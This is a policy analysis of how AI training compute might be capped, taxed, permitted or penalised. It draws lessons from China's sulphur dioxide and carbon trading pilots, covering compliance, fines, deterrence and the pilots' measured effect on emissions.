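Some writers would ban very large training runs and let nobody buy an exemption. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could do smaller ones freely. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000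 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

The limit is low enough to prevent developers from repeating some training runs they have already done. For example, DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than too low.

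Other writers disagree widely about the figure. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would prohibit training above a specific amount of compute. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27, a thousand times the lowest.

One of the proposals at 10^27 operations comes from Anthony Aguirre, whose *Keep the Future Human* argues for hard limits because they are easier to verify. Aguirre would also limit computing speed, to 10^20 operations a second according to *How to Catch a GPU*. At that speed, a developer would need about 116 days to reach the limit on total compute.

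A fixed ceiling, unlike permits, doesn't require the regulator to create scarcity, prevent hoarding or give developers a safety score. It can also tolerate larger errors in compute figures, as a reporting threshold can.

But a ceiling allows any number of runs below it, so it does little to save energy. It also treats careful and careless developers alike, so it doesn't reward safer work. Christoph's permits could reward it if evaluators could reliably tell which developers were careful.

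A compute ceiling, like a reporting threshold, also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP today using less than 10^24 FLOP in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well, though they acknowledge that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea.

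### Rationing chips and robots

Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, combines a tradable cap with separate limits on what AI can do. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The forecasters describe the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, quotes passages from a scenario in which countries let their robot and compute production grow by at most a factor of four each year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100 chips. A permit for one robot costs about $200,000. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with one of the scenario's creators, explain that the limits are meant to hold economic growth to one doubling a year and that the proceeds from permits pay for a citizens' dividend.

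A growing cap can still keep permits scarce if demand grows faster. In the scenario, the cap quadruples every year, but permits are expensive because companies want even more chips and robots than it allows.

The LessWrong review predicts that countries will find the cap very hard to divide. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to shares based on what each country already had. Chinese firms had similar disputes over grandfathering, but their government could settle them.

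Plan A uses permits to control how fast the industry grows, not to keep AI safe. For safety, Rodriguez and Cox describe a separate agreement to stop at roughly the level of top human experts, and a rule that companies publish their AI research. This seems a better use of trading than Christoph's, because a company cannot exceed the limit on dangerous abilities by buying more permits.

Christoph worries that governments could use compute monitoring for surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A against this objection. It compares the rules for chips to American rules for medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. Most people would notice little, since ordinary laptops and phones are poorly suited to training. Plan A estimates that someone would need 5% to 10% of the world's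 phones and computers to train one frontier model. If production of these devices nearly doubled, governments might have to ration them too, or make manufacturers redesign the chips.

### A tax on compute

In Bornstein and Bedi's model, a tax of 0.03 per unit has the same effect as an allowance price of 0.03, and the company again uses 5 units. The government can set the tax directly, so it doesn't have to work out how many allowances would produce that price. Companies would have no allowances to hoard and would not earn a refund by using more compute.

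The Cato Institute (2026), which is sceptical of new AI taxes, quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson as calling a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider" for slowing automation. No member of Congress had formally introduced an AI tax bill when Bloomberg Tax published *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* in 2026.

A government would have to decide whether the tax was meant mainly to reduce AI use or to raise money. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that a tax high enough to reduce AI use sharply leaves less to tax, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. The same trade-off applies to Christoph's auctions, which are supposed to limit large training runs and also pay for auditors around the world.

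Critics also call the tax too blunt. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist quoted by PYMNTS, says it would raise the cost of AI for drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* adds that smaller firms would find it hardest to pay, and both warn that development might move abroad. A tax on only the largest training runs would spare weather forecasters and most small firms. But it would fall on the companies that can most easily afford it, and a developer that expected its next model to earn billions might pay the tax and train the model anyway.

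## Penalties and compliance

Making a scheme compulsory is not enough if firms can cheaply ignore it. China had trouble with this in the 1990s and 2000s, when it tried to control sulphur dioxide with permits and trading. The carbon pilots did better, and in most of them nearly every firm eventually handed in the allowances it owed, even where the fine for not doing so was small.

### The sulphur dioxide trials

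Hart and Ma (2014), in *China's Regional Carbon Trading Experiments and the Development of a National Market*, count trials in nine cities and four provinces. In Taiyuan, an industrial city in northern China, senior officials and the Asian Development Bank backed a trial that American researchers helped design. Resources for the Future's *Demonstrating Emissions Trading in Taiyuan, China*, the researchers' own account, describes monitoring and enforcement there as "still in their infancy".

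Heggelund and colleagues, citing Hart and Ma, say the pilots had poor results because local governments failed to enforce the rules and distributed allowances unevenly and without transparency, and because there were few penalties. Karplus and Zhang, in *Incentivizing firm compliance with China's national emissions trading system*, add that firms hoarded spare allowances because they expected stricter limits later. Some pilots also covered too few firms for much trading. *Between Market and State*, a study of the pilots, calls the result a state-led "pseudomarket".

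China's ordinary sulphur dioxide rules were just as weak. Before 2007, the fines were so low that many firms paid them and went on polluting. Others installed scrubbers, which remove the gas from chimney smoke, and then left them switched off to save money. National emissions rose by 28% between 2001 and 2005, although the target was a 10% cut.

Over the next five years emissions fell by 14%, but trading was not the main reason. The central government concentrated on the largest polluters, made them install continuous monitors, raised penalties and paid power stations extra for electricity if they ran their scrubbers. It also began to judge local officials partly on pollution. Stoerk (2018), in *Effectiveness and cost of air pollution control in China*, checked the official figures against NASA satellite data and found that compliance was "initially rhetorical but later real". Stoerk also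 found that compliance did not vary with the intensity of enforcement, so the higher penalties may be only part of the explanation.

### Sanctions in the carbon pilots

All seven pilots had rules for firms that did not hand in enough allowances, but the sanctions varied widely. The table combines details from Zhang, Heggelund and colleagues, and Xie, in *China's Carbon Emissions Trading*. The last two columns give the share of firms that had complied by the end of each round, including any extension.

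| Pilot | Fine for missing allowances | Other sanctions | 2014 deadline | 2015 deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 3 to 5 times the market price | Public naming, loss of subsidies | 97.1% | 100% |
| Shenzhen | 3 to 5 times the market price | Shortfall deducted from next year's allowances | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Shanghai | 50,000 to 100,000 yuan | Shortfall deducted, entry on credit record | 100% | 100% |
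| Guangdong | 50,000 yuan | Twice the shortfall deducted | 98.9% | 100% |
| Hubei | 1 to 3 times the market price, up to 150,000 yuan | Twice the shortfall deducted | Not yet due | 100% |
| Tianjin | None | Loss of financial support for three years | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| Chongqing | None | Public exposure, loss of financial support for three years | Not yet due | 70% |

Only Beijing's and Shenzhen's legislatures passed laws on their pilots, while the other pilots relied on government orders. This mattered because, according to Karplus and Zhang, China's general law on administrative penalties limited fines to 100,000 yuan.

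Suppose a firm has 100,000 allowances, emits 125,000 tonnes and can buy the missing allowances for 50 yuan each, or 1.25 million yuan in total. If it didn't buy them, Beijing would fine it 6.25 million yuan, because the fine there was five times the market price for a firm more than 20% over its limit. Shanghai would fine it at most 100,000 yuan.

Deducting a firm's shortfall from its next year's allowances makes evasion less attractive, but on its own, a one-for-one deduction only delays compliance by a year. A firm that is 25,000 allowances short would lose 25,000 the following year. In Guangdong and Hubei it would lose 50,000, half to make up the shortfall and half as a penalty.

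### How firms came to comply

The final compliance rates include many organisations that complied late. Beijing's deadline was 15 June 2014. Three days later the city published the names of 257 organisations that had missed it, more than half of those in the scheme, and gave them until 27 June. All but twelve then complied. Forest Trends' *China's Grand Carbon Trading Experiment Experiences Highs And Lows* describes a rush to buy allowances that began only after local officials stepped up inspections and talked of fines of three to five times the market price.

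Guangdong extended its compliance deadline by almost a month, and Tianjin moved its deadline twice. In Hubei, only 112 of 138 firms had complied by the July 2015 deadline, and the other 26 complied in August after the province ordered them to. Xie writes that Shenzhen also delayed its deadline, but Zhang writes that it finished on time. Both agree that Shanghai finished on time.

The size of the fine doesn't explain these results well. Shanghai's fines were mild, but every firm complied. Tianjin had no fines, and by the second year only about 1% of its firms failed to comply. Chongqing had no fines either, and 30% failed even after a month's extension. Xie attributes this partly to the weak sanctions and partly to the pilot's late start. Chongqing had also given out so many allowances that most firms probably had enough. If so, many of the firms that failed could have complied at almost no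 cost but didn't take the scheme seriously.

Officials had other ways to get firms to comply. Shanghai put violations on a firm's credit record, where banks could see them, and sent staff to help firms that were struggling. Beijing's top leaders supported the scheme because they hoped it would reduce smog, and Karplus and Zhang write that shirking would have been embarrassing for a firm. The city could also delay approval of a violator's new projects.

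State ownership probably also helped. Karplus and Zhang describe an earlier national energy-saving programme that did not penalise firms for missing targets, but the government considered the results when it evaluated the heads of state-controlled firms. When most firms in the programme were state-controlled, only 2% failed to comply. After it expanded to include many more private firms, about 10% failed in 2012, and large private firms accounted for a disproportionate share of the failures. America's frontier AI developers are private companies, so a regulator there would have to rely more on formal penalties.

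### When a penalty deters

A firm that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that the regulator catches and punishes a violation, L is everything the firm then loses, and G is what it gains by breaking the rule. If p is one in five, the firm must stand to lose more than five times its gain.

A missing allowance is easy to detect, because the regulator can compare the firm's account with its verified emissions. A fine only slightly above the market price should therefore be enough to deter firms from falling short, if the regulator always imposes it. The European Union set its fine much higher, raising it from 40 to 100 euros a tonne when allowances cost about 15 euros.

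False reporting is much harder to detect, and a firm that successfully hides emissions still counts as compliant. High compliance rates therefore don't show that a scheme deters fraud.

The national market began with very low fines. Under the environment ministry's rules, which took effect in February 2021, the maximum for false reporting was 30,000 yuan. A power station that hid 100,000 tonnes of emissions when allowances cost 50 yuan would save 5 million yuan, so the fine alone could not deter it even if inspectors were certain to catch it. At that price, the fine exceeds the gain only for a firm that hides fewer than 600 tonnes.

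Besides paying the fine, a firm that inspectors caught hiding emissions had to correct its report and cover its true emissions. If it refused, the province would calculate the emissions itself and deduct the hidden amount from the firm's allowances for the next year. The table shows how likely detection would have to be to deter underreporting under each set of sanctions, if the price stayed at 50 yuan.

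| Sanctions | Loss if caught (million yuan) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 fine alone | 0.03 | Cannot deter |
| 2021 fine, and the firm covers its true emissions | 5.03 | Over 99% |
| The same, with an equal cut in next year's allowances | 10.03 | About 50% |
| 2024 rules, lowest fine | 30 | About 17% |
| 2024 rules, highest fine | 55 | About 9% |

The equal cut applied only to firms that refused to correct their reports, so a firm caught misreporting could avoid it by correcting its report and would lose little more than it had saved.

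### The 2024 regulation

Sustainable Investor's *China Identifies Data Fraud in Carbon Market* reports that in March 2022, shortly before the environment ministry published its findings on forged coal tests, some participants in China's annual political meetings called for tougher penalties. The State Council introduced tougher penalties in a regulation that took effect in May 2024. According to an official statement in the South China Morning Post's *China strengthens state control on carbon emissions trading*, violations had been difficult to punish because the earlier rules "lacked authority". ICAP's *China strengthens legal foundation for national ETS* (2024) notes that the new rules rank one level higher in Chinese law.

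Under the State Council's regulation, a firm that falsifies its emissions report forfeits its illegal gains and pays a fine of five to ten times that amount. If it made no such gains, or less than 500,000 yuan, the fine is between 500,000 and 2 million yuan. The managers responsible pay up to 200,000 yuan each. If the firm refuses to correct the report, the authorities cut its allowances for the next year by 50% to 100% and can order it to stop production.

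The calculation in the table assumes that "illegal gains" include money a firm saved by not buying allowances. The regulation doesn't define the term, and a court might decide that it covers only money the firm received, for example from selling allowances it should have handed in. The power station could then lose at most the 2 million yuan fine plus the 5 million it needed to cover its true emissions, so detection would have to be more than 71% likely to deter it.

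Firms that fail to hand in enough allowances now pay five to ten times the market price for each one missing. At October 2026 prices of about 95 yuan, a firm 100,000 allowances short would pay at least 47.5 million yuan, while buying the allowances would cost 9.5 million.

The regulation also punishes verifiers and testing laboratories, which the old rules did not. A verifier that falsifies data can lose its right to do verification work, and the people responsible face a five-year ban, or a lifetime ban in serious cases. These bans probably deter a small consultancy more than a fine would, since its staff depend on the work for their living. California could do something similar by removing dishonest auditors from its new register.

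### Fines under AI laws

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The American fines are tiny compared with the cost of frontier training. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP takes about 350 million chip-hours on the chips in the earlier examples. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, that costs $700 million, so a $1 million fine would add about 0.14%.

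However, the fine should be compared with what a developer gains by breaking the law, not with the cost of a run. If a developer could save $500,000 by not publishing a safety framework, a $1 million fine would probably be enough, because anyone can see whether the document exists. But the same fine could not deter a developer from hiding a worrying test result to avoid a six-week delay that would cost it $100 million, even if discovery were certain. California would have to prove a hundred separate violations for the fines to match that gain.

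The European maximum is much higher. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could pay up to $600 million, so the fine would deter it from hiding the test result if the chance of punishment were above one in six. This assumes the Commission would impose the maximum, which it is not required to do.

Resources for the Future advised China to fine firms for each tonne of excess emissions rather than for each violation, according to Forest Trends. An AI regulator could likewise base the fine for an unreported training run on the compute it used. With the chips and prices above, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so a fine of five times that would be about $700 million. Fines based on compute would suit a reporting duty or a compute cap, but they would be a poor punishment for a false safety report, since a small run can produce a dangerous model.

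Better detection would also make the existing fines more effective. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers, and the Chinese regulation requires officials to keep informants' names confidential. But better detection alone would not deter violations that gain a company more than the maximum fine.

### Sanctions other than fines

A regulator can also take away something the developer needs, such as access to a market. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that earned $5 billion a year in Europe would lose nearly $100 million for each week it was shut out of the market, more than any likely fine under SB 53.

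Governments could also stop companies from selling chips to a developer that broke the rules. This would work slowly, because the developer could keep using the chips it had and would fall behind only as its competitors bought newer ones. Cutting off its cloud services would take effect at once, but would do little to a company with its own data centres, such as Google or xAI. Some cloud companies would also be reluctant to cut off a developer they had invested in.

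A very severe sanction may deter less than it seems to, because governments hesitate to use it. Chinese officials can order a power station to stop production, but the region would lose its electricity. State power companies have often outranked the city governments that were supposed to police them. Local officials who missed environmental targets could in theory forfeit credit for all their other achievements, but Karplus and Zhang found little evidence of how often this happened.

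Withdrawing an AI model would be similarly awkward if hospitals and government departments relied on it. If a regulator had a 20% chance of detecting a violation and only a 10% chance of then banning the model, the chance of punishment would be 2%. To deter the violation, the ban would have to cost the developer more than fifty times what the violation gained them.

It would be easier to stop a developer from starting new large training runs while letting it keep serving customers with its existing models. China's cuts to the next year's allowances work similarly, restricting what a firm can do later without closing it immediately. A regulator that issued permits for large runs could withhold the next one. California and New York can't do this, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require permits.

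## Whether the pilots reduced emissions

Large emitters in the pilot regions probably did cut their emissions more than similar firms elsewhere, but economists disagree about how much of the difference the pilots caused. Local officials were also enforcing demanding energy targets, and one careful study finds no sign that the pilots cut emissions any further.

Figures from a single region can't show whether the pilots reduced emissions. Duke Kunshan University reports that among companies in Shanghai's pilot, emissions in 2019 were down by 8.7% in power, 12.6% in petrochemicals and 14% in steel. But emissions might have fallen without the pilot. *Norms and flexibility* notes that Shanghai also replaced old production equipment and coal-fired boilers between 2011 and 2015.

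Most researchers therefore use difference-in-differences. They compare the change in regulated firms' emissions with the change at similar unregulated firms, and attribute the gap to the pilots. If emissions fall by 10% at regulated firms and 4% at unregulated ones, the estimated effect is a reduction of six percentage points. This works only if both groups' emissions would have changed by the same percentage without the pilots, which nobody can observe directly.

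### Evidence from firms' tax records

Jingbo Cui of Duke Kunshan University and three colleagues published one such study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021. Using the tax records of manufacturers and utilities from 2009 to 2015, they matched each regulated firm with a similar unregulated firm in the same industry. They checked that the two groups were alike before comparing their emissions.

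Cui and colleagues estimate that the pilots reduced regulated firms' total emissions by 16.7% and their emissions per unit of output by 9.7%. Firms used less energy and switched to lower-carbon fuels. They also employed fewer people and used less capital, but became more productive.

If both percentages describe the same firms, they imply that output fell by 7% or 8%, which would account for roughly two-fifths of the cut in emissions. Cui and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in output, but their estimate could be too imprecise to detect a real fall of that size.

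The cuts were larger where allowances depended on past emissions, where prices were higher and where firms traded more. This pattern is the study's best evidence that the market itself contributed to the cuts, since an ordinary government order to save energy would not obviously produce it. But the pilots also differed in other ways. For example, Beijing had one of the highest prices, but its leaders also wanted to reduce smog, so its firms had more than one reason to burn less coal.

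### Why power stations burned less coal

Cao, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *When carbon emission trading meets a regulated industry*, used data on thousands of power plants from 2005 to 2017. They found that coal-fired plants in the pilots burned significantly less coal because they generated less electricity. The plants did not become more efficient.

Cao and colleagues doubt that plants chose to generate less to save allowances, because allowances cost little compared with the state-set price of electricity and plants lost money by generating less. The older plant in the earlier example had to buy 2.50 yuan of allowances for each extra MWh. If it could sell that MWh for, say, 400 yuan, the cost of allowances would give it little reason to generate less.

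Cao and colleagues think government decisions are the more likely cause of the lower output. *Harvard Researchers on Carbon Market Pilots Effectiveness in Reducing Emissions*, the Harvard-China Project's summary of the study, attributes the reduction to orders from the dispatch authorities, which decide how much each plant generates.

The pilots may still have influenced those orders. If officials ordered coal plants to run less to keep a pilot within its emissions cap, the pilot reduced coal use, though the allowance price contributed little. Non-coal power stations in the pilot regions generated more, which is consistent with such a policy but equally consistent with a campaign against smog.

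Qian, Gong and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Structural substitution rather than efficiency improvement in thermal power sector*, using data on more than 1,000 coal-fired generating units. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how an effect varies from one unit to another. They found that the pilots reduced coal use, mainly because units generated less and generation shifted towards larger coal units. Efficiency barely improved at first and later got worse.

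Shifting generation from small units to large ones saves coal even if no unit becomes more efficient. If a small unit burns 0.33 tonnes of coal per MWh and a large one burns 0.30, moving a million MWh from the small unit to the large one saves 30,000 tonnes.

Qian and colleagues find that strict benchmarks and the state's dispatch system both encouraged the shift. Higher prices and more active trading helped improve efficiency, but their effect on the amount of coal burned was uncertain.

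The satellite evidence is less favourable to the pilots. Chen (2022), in *Evaluating Power Sector Emissions under China's Regional Carbon ETS Pilots*, used NASA data to estimate sulphur dioxide emissions from 346 large, fairly isolated coal-fired power stations. The stations' emissions fell overall between 2010 and 2019, but emissions from those in the pilots rose by 5% to 7% relative to the others. Chen attributes this relative rise to intensity limits rewarding cleaner plants for producing more.

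Satellite readings are a useful check on the figures power companies report, because the companies can't forge them. But sulphur dioxide is a poor guide to carbon dioxide, because scrubbers remove only the sulphur. Chen's result also seems to contradict the finding that coal plants in the pilots generated less, though both could be right because Chen looked only at large power stations. If generation moved from small units to large ones, the large ones could have burned more coal while the total fell.

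### The energy targets that officials already had

China was also cutting emissions without trading, through the energy and carbon targets in its five-year plans. Provinces divided their targets among cities, which divided theirs among counties.

Officials, whose promotion depended partly on the results, passed the pressure on to firms. They could offer loans and other government resources to those that cooperated.

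Many firms were subject to both the targets and a pilot. The main national energy-saving programme covered about 17,000 companies, most of which used more than 10,000 tonnes of coal a year or the equivalent in other fuels. Shanghai and Guangdong used about the same threshold for their pilots. In Shanghai, the programme and the pilot also served the same local goals of cutting energy use by 18% and carbon dioxide emissions by 19% per unit of GDP.

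The pilot regions also had some of the strictest energy-saving targets. The highest provincial target for 2011 to 2015 was 18%. Five provincial governments had that target, and three of them, Tianjin, Shanghai and Guangdong, ran pilots.

*The Incremental Impact of China's Carbon Trading Pilots* (Lu, Pollitt and colleagues, 2023) tries to separate the effect of the pilots from that of the targets. It uses data on 33 industries in 30 provinces from 2006 to 2019 and a triple-difference method, which adds a comparison between industries in the same province. The invented figures below show how the method works.

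| | Emissions before | Emissions after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot province, heavy industry (regulated) | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Pilot province, light industry (unregulated) | 50 | 45 | −10% |
| Other province, heavy industry | 100 | 105 | +5% |
| Other province, light industry | 50 | 52.5 | +5% |

Emissions from heavy industry fell by 15 percentage points more in the pilot province than in the other province. Light industry shows the same gap even though the pilot did not regulate it, so something else in the pilot province, such as a stricter energy target, probably caused both gaps. Subtracting the gap for light industry from the gap for heavy industry leaves no effect for the pilot.

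The real figures follow this pattern. Before Lu and colleagues allow for other changes in each province, the pilots seem to have cut emissions by 17.4%, close to Cui's 16.7%. Afterwards, the estimate is a 1.7% rise, too small to distinguish from zero. Lu and colleagues also gave more weight to industries with high emissions, because officials put the most pressure on large emitters. The result held when they left out Tianjin and Chongqing, the weakest pilots, and when they used only data from 2011 onwards.

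However, the pilots may have had an effect too small to detect. The margin of error around the 1.7% estimate runs from a cut of about 11% to a rise of about 16%. The pilots also regulated only the larger firms in each industry. If those firms produced 60% of an industry's emissions and cut their emissions by 16.7%, the industry's total would fall by 10%, which is within that range. The 2023 working paper states that the pilots "produced no additional carbon abatement effect". The journal version, *The Incremental Impact of China's Carbon Trading Pilots on Carbon Abatement* (Lu, Pollitt and colleagues, 2025), more carefully reports "no significant evidence" of one.

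Lu and colleagues tested whether trading achieved the same cuts more cheaply than government orders alone, and found no significant gain in regulated industries' output. If trading had made the cuts cheaper, those industries should have lost less output.

### How a carbon price can have no effect

Suppose a steelworks could make three cuts in its emissions, costing 20, 40 and 60 yuan a tonne. Local officials make it carry out the first two to meet their energy target. A pilot then opens, and allowances cost 28 yuan, which Chen gives as the average price in the early pilots. The steelworks will buy allowances rather than make the remaining cut at 60 yuan, so the pilot does not reduce its emissions any further. Without the energy target, the allowance price would have been a good reason to make the first cut.

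Allowances can keep a positive price even when they don't change anyone's behaviour. Lu and colleagues suggest that firms kept spare allowances because they expected tighter limits later, and because the governments did not publish the total emissions of regulated firms, which would have shown the size of the surplus.

Air pollution rules also held down the price of allowances, as Zhang, Wang and Du argued. A low price can still encourage some cuts in emissions, but Cui and colleagues' estimate of a one-sixth reduction looks rather large for allowances this cheap.

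### Why the results differ

Lu and colleagues criticise Cui's comparison group. Cui and colleagues matched regulated firms with others in the same industry, but a match could be in another province, where officials had a different energy target. They allowed for such differences only as a check on their main results. They also accounted for whether a firm belonged to the national energy-saving programme, but not for how strictly its province applied the programme.

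Gao, Liao and He, in *Effects and Mechanism of Carbon Emission Trading Scheme on Carbon Emission Reduction*, also applied the triple-difference method, to 15 industries in 30 provinces from 1999 to 2019, and still found significant cuts in emissions. The choice of industries, years and weights probably affects the result as much as the method does.

The triple-difference method can also hide a real effect. Firms knew from 2011 that the pilots were coming, and some not on the first list may have expected to join later. *Evaluating regional carbon emissions trading in China* finds that expectations led to cuts across the economy at first, and the carbon price later drove cuts in the regulated industries. If so, Lu and colleagues subtracted part of the pilots' effect when they subtracted the cuts in unregulated industries.

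Early action also makes it harder to compare emissions before and after a pilot began. If a firm cut its emissions by 5% in 2012 to prepare for a pilot and by another 5% in 2014, a researcher who treated 2012 as a normal year would miss half the effect. Grandfathering biased estimates in the other direction, because firms that inflated their early emissions to get more allowances would seem to cut more later.

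Lu and colleagues point out that emissions in the pilot regions' regulated industries were already declining relative to others before 2014, which they attribute to the energy targets. Preparation for the pilots could also explain a decline in 2012 or 2013, but not one that began before the pilots were announced.

If production moves to unregulated factories, a pilot can look more effective than it was. Suppose a regulated factory shifts a tenth of its production to an unregulated factory that researchers use for comparison. The regulated factory's emissions fall by 10% and the other's rise by 10%, so the pilot seems to have made a difference of 20 percentage points, although total emissions are the same. Lu and colleagues cite research on an earlier energy-saving programme in which 40% of the output that regulated firms lost moved to other firms in the same corporate group.

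The evidence is mixed on whether emissions moved to regions without pilots. Cao and colleagues found no sign that emissions from power plants had moved to other provinces. *Imperfect (Re)allocation in Imperfect Markets* (Van Biesebroeck and Zheng, 2024) found that pilot regions imported more electricity from regions without pilots.

Van Biesebroeck and Zheng also argue that studying only factories or only power plants is misleading. A factory that replaces a coal boiler with an electric one cuts its own emissions, but a power station has to generate the electricity. They therefore combined estimates for households, factories, power plants and trade between provinces. By their rough calculation, the pilots reduced energy use by 23% in Beijing, Tianjin and Shanghai, and by 9% in Guangdong, Hubei and Chongqing.

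Van Biesebroeck and Zheng link the larger reduction to the absolute limits that the three cities set for industries other than power. But researchers disagree about which pilots had absolute limits. Van Biesebroeck and Zheng say Chongqing used intensity limits, while Lu and colleagues say it allocated a fixed total based on past emissions. Lu and colleagues found no significant effect from either kind of limit.

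The case against a large effect seems stronger than the case for one. Many of the pilot regions had strict energy targets, and Lu and colleagues found an effect slightly larger than Cui's that disappeared when they controlled for differences between provinces. The studies of power stations also suggest that the amount of coal burned depended on officials' decisions rather than the carbon price. A modest effect is still quite possible, particularly in industries other than power, where firms had more control over their output.

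### Building capacity without cutting emissions

Lu and colleagues do not consider the pilots a failure, because the government also introduced them to learn about carbon markets. Chen credits the pilots with giving China the institutions and technical knowledge for its national market. On this view, a pilot that cut no emissions could still be worthwhile if firms learned to measure their emissions and officials learned to run a registry and enforce deadlines.

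This defence suits anyone who wants to call the pilots a success whatever happened to emissions. The officials who set them up had also hoped to meet their targets more cheaply, and there is little evidence that they did. But the pilots had value as training whether or not they reduced emissions. Firms in Beijing made fewer reporting errors, and most pilots reached nearly full compliance. The later forgeries in the national market show that this training did not stop fraud.

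The claim that the pilots "worked" therefore supports compulsory reporting of AI compute better than compute allowances. The case for tradable allowances requires evidence that trading itself was useful, and none of these studies compares a pilot with an otherwise identical scheme without trading. Even if Cui's estimate is right, a fixed limit for each firm might have produced the same cut in emissions, though probably at a higher cost.

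The effect of a cap on AI compute would be even harder to measure. Cui and colleagues could match regulated firms with unregulated ones, but there are few frontier developers, and a national law would probably cover all the domestic ones. Chip supply, export controls and investors also affect how much compute developers use, so if growth slowed after a cap took effect, a regulator would struggle to tell whether the cap was responsible. A reporting rule is easier to evaluate because an auditor can compare the reported figure with the developer's records.

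## Regional trials and the problem of relocation

China's government set up the seven pilots to learn how a national carbon market should work. A government that wants to regulate AI compute could also begin with a trial, and a trial of compulsory reporting might take only a few months. A regional trial of compute limits would be less useful, because a developer can move a training run more easily than a power company can move a power station.

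### What made the pilots a trial

Chinese governments often test a policy in a few places before adopting it nationally. Heilmann (2008), in *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, describes a system in which local officials can try new policies but the central government keeps ultimate control. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, searched 19,812 government documents and identified 633 such experiments since 1980. Typically, a ministry publishes guidelines and each chosen locality writes its own plan. The ministry may add places in later waves. The policy becomes national if the ministry likes the results; otherwise the trial quietly stops expanding, as happened in about 46% of cases.

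The carbon pilots followed the same pattern. In its 2011 notice, the NDRC listed the gradual creation of a domestic carbon market among its aims. It considered which regions had applied, told the chosen ones to set aside staff and money, and required them to submit their plans for review before carrying them out. Within those limits, the regions could design their markets as they liked. Seven unconnected local laws might have varied just as much, but nobody would have been responsible for comparing them or had the authority to extend the best rules nationwide.

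The seven pilot regions ranged from Shenzhen, with its hundreds of manufacturers, to Hubei, with its heavy industry, but Wang and Yang count all of them among the most developed places in China. More than 80% of the policy experiments in their data took place in areas that were richer, on average, than those left out. Local governments also spent almost 5% more on the policy area being tested during a trial, and this extra spending did not recur when the policy went national.

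A policy can therefore look better in a trial than it will elsewhere, and Wang and Yang find that the central government does not fully allow for this. The government was more likely to adopt a policy when the areas testing it received windfalls from land sales, although the windfalls were unrelated to the policy's merits.

The choice of regions may have mattered for carbon trading too. The first big case of forged coal tests came from Inner Mongolia, a major coal producer that had no pilot. A pilot there might also have missed the forgery, but regulating Beijing's universities and offices was unlikely to reveal much about how power stations handle coal samples.

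### What the national market kept

*China's Carbon Market* (Heggelund, Stensdal and Duan, 2022) traces several national rules to the pilots. The table compares some of the pilots' rules with those of the national market when it opened.

| | Pilots | National market in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Free allowances | Some moved from past emissions to benchmarks and actual output | Benchmarks and actual output |
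| Limit on daily price changes | Shanghai cut its limit from 30% to 10% | 10% |
| Auctions | Tested in some pilots | None |
| Fines for missing allowances | Up to five times the market price in Beijing and Shenzhen | At most 30,000 yuan |
| Type of limit | Absolute caps in some pilots | Intensity limit |

Experts from the pilots also helped write the national measurement guidelines, which covered 24 industries by 2016. Shanghai won the bid to host the trading platform, and Wuhan, Hubei's capital, won the bid to host the registry.

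The national market mostly kept the rules that companies found easiest to accept. Free allowances made them less reluctant to join, while auctions would have raised their costs. Auctions had also caused disputes within government over the revenue. Guangdong wanted to spend it on low-carbon projects, but local finance officials wanted it for the general budget, and the designers of the national market faced the same objection.

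The national market did not keep the pilots' high fines because a ministry could not impose them through its own rules. The pilots had already made this problem clear when the NDRC sent the State Council a draft of a stronger regulation in 2015, but the regulation did not take effect until 2024.

Regulators could learn little from the pilots about coordination between national ministries. When the environment ministry took over carbon trading from the NDRC in 2018, the NDRC's climate staff moved to the ministry, but local environmental officials were unfamiliar with the market and needed training.

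Some local rules were probably meant to be temporary. *Adaptive Policy Innovations and the Construction of Emission Trading Schemes in China* distinguishes local inventions that suit a national market from those useful only at the start. Shanghai's last-day auction, which encouraged inexperienced firms to trade earlier, seems to belong to the second group.

The pilots still serve as trials. S&P Global (2024) reports that Shenzhen, Beijing and Shanghai had begun to regulate data centres, hotels and shopping malls, while Tianjin had added oil and gas extraction.

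### Whether the slow start helped

Almost ten years passed between the NDRC's notice and the first national trade. Heggelund, Stensdal and Duan argue that this slow start improved the market's chances of success, because officials could find and correct problems on a small scale instead of improvising during a hurried launch. They call this "internal learning", which requires a government to set aside time for trials and revisions.

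The first year of national trading counted against this argument. After a decade of preparation, the system still could not reliably catch forged coal tests. The article appeared on 17 March 2022, three days after the environment ministry published its findings on the forged data.

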